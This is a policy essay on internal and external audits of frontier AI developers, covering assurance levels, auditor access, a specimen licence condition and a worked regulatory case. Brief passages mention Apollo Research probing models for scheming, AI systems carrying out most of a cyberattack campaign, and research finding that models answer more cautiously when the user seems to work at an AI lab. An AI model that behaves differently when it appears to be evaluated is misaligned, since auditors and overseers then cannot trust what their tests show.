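*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an internal audit function is not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. The company pays its internal auditors, so outsiders have no reason to take their word, however honest the auditors are. The paper proposes that outside auditors with deep access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. An outside firm that works for several developers can also compare them and pass on good practices.

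Brundage and colleagues divide external audits into four levels of assurance. The costs are their own rough estimates, and the dates are what they thought possible as of January 2026.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice; systems the company did not disclose | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
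| 2. Moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Stay for years, with full access to models and a view of major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
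| 4. Very high | Monitor continuously, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Outsiders still miss a lot at these two levels. They might correctly conclude that a company's best-known product is under control but never see an internal model with much wider permissions. They don't get continuous presence and free access until level 3, whereas an internal team can have both from the start if the board supports it.

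Outsiders who get that close may also lose some of their independence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a proposal that Dario Amodei of Anthropic made in September 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish what they find. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, objected that the evaluators would go to the staff drinks on Friday and find it hard to criticise their new friends.

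An auditor needs to be close to the developer to get information and distant from it to stay independent, so it makes sense to have both internal and external audits. Brundage and colleagues describe external audits as a complement to internal safety practices. If a legislator could require only one, an external audit at level 2 would probably do more for public trust. But an internal team is more likely to notice in time that researchers tested the wrong version of a model, because the team is present when the testing happens.

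### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues identify four choices in setting up internal audit at a developer: what to audit, how often, what the auditors may see and who does the work. A regulator has to decide which of these to set by rule and which to leave to the company.

The choice of what to audit affects how long the results stay true. Suppose auditors confirm in March that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. Their conclusion depends on the model, the filters around it and the tricks known in March for getting past them. By June the company may have trained the model further or connected it to new tools, and users will have found new tricks. The March result may then be wrong even though nobody was careless.

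Now suppose the auditors also confirm that only the chief executive may override a failed test. That finding stays true until the company changes its rules. A company usually changes its rules less often than its models, and leaves a written record when it does, so assurance about governance tends to last longer than assurance about models. There are exceptions, though. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in under five months of 2026.

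But an audit result that stays valid longer may also reveal less. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known software flaws unpatched, and hackers exploited them. An audit of governance alone could have given Equifax a good report. A condition for AI developers should therefore cover models, the systems around them and governance.

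Auditors also have to decide how often to revise their plan, because the threats change. Gomez and colleagues mention that in August 2025 Anthropic said that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, so an audit plan that a board approved in July would have been out of date by the end of the year.

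Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for governance and stable systems. They would audit fast-changing, high-risk subjects more often, particularly after an incident, and use short reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software could continuously check records such as access logs, but someone would then have to audit the software. Even a short review takes up to half of the 110 days between major model releases, so auditors could not conduct one for every change.

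A single audit interval would be wrong for most subjects. Brundage and colleagues suggest a better approach: each audit result should state what it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and should lapse when any of these changes materially. The company could then rely on a March result in June only if it could show that there had been no such change.

Auditors' access is a harder problem, because the evidence they most need is often the most valuable to a thief. Organisation charts are fairly harmless, but written procedures can show an attacker where the defences are, and interviews and incident records reveal how staff get around the rules. Technical material, above all the model files, is the most dangerous to lose.

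One solution is tiered access, in which each auditor sees only what a task requires. An auditor who examines release decisions can read policies on the ordinary company network, while a few technical specialists examine model files and detailed test results in a clean room, a computer system with no outside network connection where they can inspect material but can't take it away. The company disables copying and screen capture, and a log records everything the auditors do. For the most sensitive items, they may have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters.

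A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they may run. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research examine the hidden reasoning of two of its models for signs of scheming.

These arrangements remove the best excuse for refusing access, since a manager who fears a leak can offer a clean room instead. However, whoever reads the clean room's log can see what the auditors are looking for and might warn the people under audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the audited company can't observe the tests. For an internal team, it might be enough to have a simpler rule that bars security staff from sharing the log with the managers under audit. Auditors also need to talk to people, since, as Chiodo told Krywko, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

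Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists, an arrangement that fits well with tiered access. But there may not be enough specialists. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, or that role can't be audited. Developers pay such experts very well to build models, and a safety researcher who becomes an auditor leaves a gap in safety research. If six developers each needed 12 auditors, they would be competing for 72 people.

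The shortage is real, but most audits don't require people who meet Chiodo's standard. Ordinary IT and security auditors know how to examine access controls, logs and incident response. If four of the 12 auditors at each company needed a deep understanding of tests for dangerous capabilities, the six companies would need 24 of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers for external audits, and some of them could also help internal teams. A regulator could introduce model audits last, but the early ones would probably still be weak, and directors should know this when they read them.

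### A specimen condition

The draft below is an illustration, and no government or company has proposed it. It assumes that a legislature already requires companies to hold a licence to develop frontier AI models.

| Subject | Text of the clause | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The company must have an internal audit function that tests whether its safety controls work. The function covers all the company's frontier models, including those it uses only internally. | Insurance, with the broad scope from banking |
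| Reporting line | The head of internal audit reports to a board committee of independent directors. The committee appoints the head, sets the head's pay and approves the audit plan. | Banking |
| Reductions | The company must file a description of the function's authority, staff and access. It may not reduce any of these until the regulator agrees in writing. The regulator must answer within 30 days. | US nuclear plants, with the protection of staff from UK nuclear sites |
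| Dismissal | If the head of internal audit is leaving, for any reason, the company must tell the regulator within five working days and explain why. | Banking in the EU and the UK |
| Overdue findings | The company must report any finding graded "high" that is still open 90 days after its original due date. | US rail transit, where operators report on corrective actions every year |

The clause on reductions is the most important, and its effectiveness depends on the description the company files. The regulator should therefore refuse any description that omits the number of auditors, the records they can open without asking, or how often they will audit each high-risk subject. Committing to an audit frequency also requires the company to add auditors as it grows.

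Some changes, such as new job titles, should not need approval, because reviewing them would waste the regulator's time. An AI regulator could publish a list of routine exceptions, like the NRC's list in the Federal Register (1999). The company would also need to be able to cut off an auditor's access immediately if it suspected a leak. It could do this without approval if it told the regulator the same day and gave another auditor the same access.

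The dismissal clause requires only notice, so that the regulator does not share the blame for keeping a bad auditor. It also covers resignations, because managers can force them.

Schuett notes that laws in other industries often require internal audit in general terms and leave the details to lower-level rules. Legislators could do the same here by putting the five duties in a statute and letting the regulator set the numbers.

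Some experts would say that requiring audits is premature because auditors have no adequate standard to audit against. Krywko reported in September that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit, and Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. If a government required audits anyway, companies might only be paying for opinions that the public would mistake for proof of safety.

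For many audits, though, the company's own promises are a sufficient standard. If its safety framework requires a test of the final version of each model, auditors don't need an industry standard to check whether the company ran that test. The regulator would have to insist that the framework contain definite promises, as it would with the description of the audit function.

The criticism is right about the harder question of whether a test would reveal a dangerous model. In-house auditors may even be at a disadvantage. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor who tests a model from a company account might therefore see better behaviour than a criminal would.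 For now, audits under this condition could show fairly reliably whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough.

The condition would also cost small companies proportionally more. A team that costs $6 million a year would take 1.2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 12% at one that earns $50 million. Large developers could easily afford it and might welcome a rule that keeps out new competitors. Even Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells such assessments, warned in *Schellman CEO* that very expensive assurance would exclude smaller firms.

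Legislators would do better to base any exemption on what a company's models can do than on its revenue, such as the $500 million threshold for the main duties in California's law. Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling products. Such a company could have a very dangerous model and almost no revenue. Small companies could be allowed a small audit function, perhaps one head of audit who hires specialists when necessary. They would still spend a larger share of their income on audits than Google would, which seems fair if their models are just as dangerous.

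### One case under three kinds of rule

Suppose a licensed developer plans to release a new model in six weeks and wants to merge its 12-person audit team into its research department. The vice-president for research says the auditors keep requesting records the researchers need for the launch, and the two groups would work faster together. Nobody would lose their job, and the head of audit would become the vice-president's deputy.

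On day 1 the company files its plan. As under the NRC's rule for packaging radioactive material, the company gives the reason for the change and explains why the audit function would still meet the requirements. The explanation would be the hardest part to write, because the company would have to set out how the auditors could freely criticise their own boss.

The regulator then compares the plan with the description it has accepted. The auditors' access might improve, since they would sit with the researchers. There would still be 12 staff, though the regulator should ask how many would still be auditing if the launch ran late. But the auditors' authority would clearly fall, because their head would no longer report to the board committee. The merger would also fail the NRC's test of independence from cost and schedule, because the vice-president is responsible for a launch in six weeks.

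The regulator should reject any argument from the company that better access makes up for the weaker reporting line, because the clause protects authority, staff and access separately. Auditors who can see everything are little use to the directors if the vice-president decides what the directors hear. The regulator should also ask for a list of unfinished audits. If the team is halfway through an audit of the new model's biological tests, the merger would give control of that audit to the person who wants to launch the model.

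On day 20 the regulator refuses, but says the auditors may move their desks to the research floor and share the researchers' record system as long as they keep a separate head, budget and reporting line. The company can still release the model on day 42, because the refusal only leaves the audit team as it was.

A company could reasonably complain that even this is too slow for AI. Frontier developers reorganise often, and Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. The 60-day wait that US nuclear operators may face would take up more than half the time between major AI releases. Companies might also delay improvements to avoid the paperwork, as nuclear operators said they did.

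The draft avoids most of these problems. It covers only the audit function, has a shorter deadline and lets the company strengthen the function without asking permission. It still delays changes that weaken the function, as intended.

A more serious danger is that the regulator has too few staff to answer within 30 days. Unlike the NRC's rules for new plants (eCFR), the draft does not treat a lack of response as approval, so legislators would have to give companies another remedy, such as a quick appeal to a court.

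Now suppose the company merges the teams on day 10 without waiting for an answer. The regulator could order the company to restore the audit team and could block the model's release until it does. If several auditors had resigned in the meantime, rebuilding the team could take months, so a sensible company would not take the risk.

The company might reply that its merged team is still as good as its competitors' teams. That would not help if the regulator followed the NRC's 1983 policy, set out in *Enforcement of License Conditions in Material Licenses*. Under that policy, the NRC cites companies for breaking their licence conditions even if these are stricter than the minimum in its guidance.

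The case would end differently if the company only had to notify the regulator. It could merge the teams on day 1 and, if the law allowed 30 days, report the merger on day 30. The regulator would have 12 days left to ask questions, but could not reverse the merger or delay the release. Requiring advance notice would be somewhat better, because the regulator could object publicly while the company could still change its plans.

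Under a voluntary pledge such as the White House accord, the company would not have to file anything. It could even claim to be keeping its promise, because it would still have an internal team that checks controls. The public might learn of the merger only if an auditor resigned and talked about it.

| | Approval | Notice only | Voluntary pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator learns of the merger | Before it happens | By day 30 | Perhaps never |
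| Who decides whether the auditors are still independent | The regulator | The company | The company |
| Where the auditors are on release day | In a separate team | In the research department | In the research department |
| What the company risks by merging anyway | A delayed release | Nothing, if it reports on time | Bad publicity |

### A team that survives but finds little

The approval rule saves the audit team in this case, but it can't make the team effective. Legal protection could even make a bad team more harmful. A company that must keep 12 auditors will keep them whether or not they find anything. The regulator will count them, the directors will feel reassured, and after a few years everyone involved may treat the team's existence as evidence that the models are safe. Wells Fargo's large audit department reassured its board in much the same way.

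Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in external audits. If the standards are too rigid, auditors follow the procedure and miss the real risks. If they are too flexible, companies look for lenient auditors, and auditors cut corners. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change as AI does.

The specimen condition leaves the methods open too, but a company could comply with most of it while employing mediocre auditors. The clause on overdue findings might encourage them to grade a serious problem as "medium". A regulator could detect this by reading a sample of the auditors' working papers or by planting harmless faults for them to find. But if the auditors missed most of the faults, the condition would give the regulator no power to act, because it prohibits only reductions and so doesn't cover a team that was poor from the start.

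Legislators could close this gap with a sixth clause, borrowed from bank supervision. The regulator would rate companies' audit functions and bar any company with a weak rating from releasing new models until its auditors improve. To rate them fairly, the regulator would need staff who understand AI audits at least as well as the auditors do.
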